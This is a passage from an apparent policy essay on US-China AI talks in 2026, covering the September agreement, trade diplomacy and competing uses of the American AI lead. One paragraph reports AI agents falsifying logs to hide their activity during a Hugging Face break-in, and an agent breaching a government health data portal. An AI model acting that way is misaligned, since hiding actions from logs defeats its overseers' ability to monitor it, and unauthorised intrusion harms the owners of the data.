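Diffusion also makes hostile measures more harmful to the country that takes them. In July, MacCarthy (2026) argued in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that the dialogue offered both governments a way out of a growing effort to block each other's models. Companies and researchers in each country use the other's models, so a ban would hurt the country that imposed it. The September agreement doesn't take this opportunity. China's published list mentions neither restrictions on its open-weight models nor the release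 of American ones.

Shared alarm about AI explains what the talks cover better than why they began. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report published by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Trump and Xi had already agreed to hold talks in May, so these incidents can't have caused that decision. Mythos is a more plausible cause, because Anthropic announced it in April and both governments were worried about its hacking skills.

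However, the break-ins may have influenced the incident channel. In May, Bessent spoke about models spreading to non-state actors. After the September summit, he also listed uncontrollable AI agents among the possible topics, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The addition would fit with officials having been alarmed by the summer's accidents, though Bessent may simply have given a fuller list the second time. The incidents fell well short of a Cuban missile crisis for AI, because American agents caused them and neither government feared an imminent attack by the other. According to CNBC, Hugging Face, an American company, used a Chinese open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to deal with the break-in.

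Trade diplomacy best explains when and how the governments talked. The Treasury led for the United States, negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations, and the agreement came in a package with lower tariffs and the loan of two pandas to Atlanta's zoo. The trade promises were much more precise than those on AI. The two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the White House said China planned to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028. Their new Board of Trade had met by 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, while the rules for the AI channel remained undefined.

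The tariff truce, which the two countries had extended until 10 January 2027, also gave Beijing a reason not to retaliate immediately against the chip rule. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that China should avoid reimposing rare-earth controls because that would destroy the truce. She thought Beijing wanted to work with Trump against more hostile members of his administration. That strategy could calm the rivalry for a time, but it depends on Trump, whose party lost control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November.

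The most plausible explanation is that fear of what the models could do put AI on the two presidents' agenda, and a trade negotiation already under way gave officials somewhere to discuss it. Trade does not explain why AI accidents became a subject for the presidents, since the tariff deal could have gone ahead without it.

### The American lead as an argument

Dario Amodei's call in September to slow frontier development made the size of the American lead more important. He argues that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down. If so, a longer lead should make the United States more willing to slow down. Current and former American officials used the lead to support quite different conclusions.

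| Speaker | View of the lead | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent, May | The United States is ahead | It can negotiate with China |
| Amodei, September | It limits how far democracies can slow down | They should slow down within that limit |
| Trump, September | At least a year, perhaps two | No slowing down and no sharing |
| Chris McGuire, after the September summit | China is close enough to believe it can catch up | Cooperation will be difficult |

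McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could support (VOA), though he thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. His view fits the alarming reading of fast following, because a follower with a realistic chance of catching up has less reason to accept limits that would preserve the leader's advantage.

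Trump's estimate of the American lead, "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", is about twice the six to eight months that the better tests suggest. If he is right, the United States has more room to slow down than most advocates of slowing down assume. In Gan's simplest model, a follower takes at least as long as its present lag to catch up with a leader that stops, so China would need at least 12 to 18 months. If China depended on American progress as much as in Gan's main case, it would need two to three years. Growth in Chinese compute would shorten those times, but by Trump's figures the United States could still pause briefly without losing its lead.

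Trump drew the opposite conclusion. In 2026 he cited a wide lead as a reason not to slow down, a year after OpenAI had cited a narrow and shrinking lead as a reason to build faster. This supports Zilan Qian's suspicion that no lead would feel large enough. If both narrow and wide leads are treated as reasons to keep going, better measurements of the gap won't persuade Washington to stop.

Beijing's position has a similar weakness, because its appeals for restraint also serve its interest in closing the gap. China could make those appeals more credible by offering limits on its own models, but neither the September list nor the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting includes such an offer.
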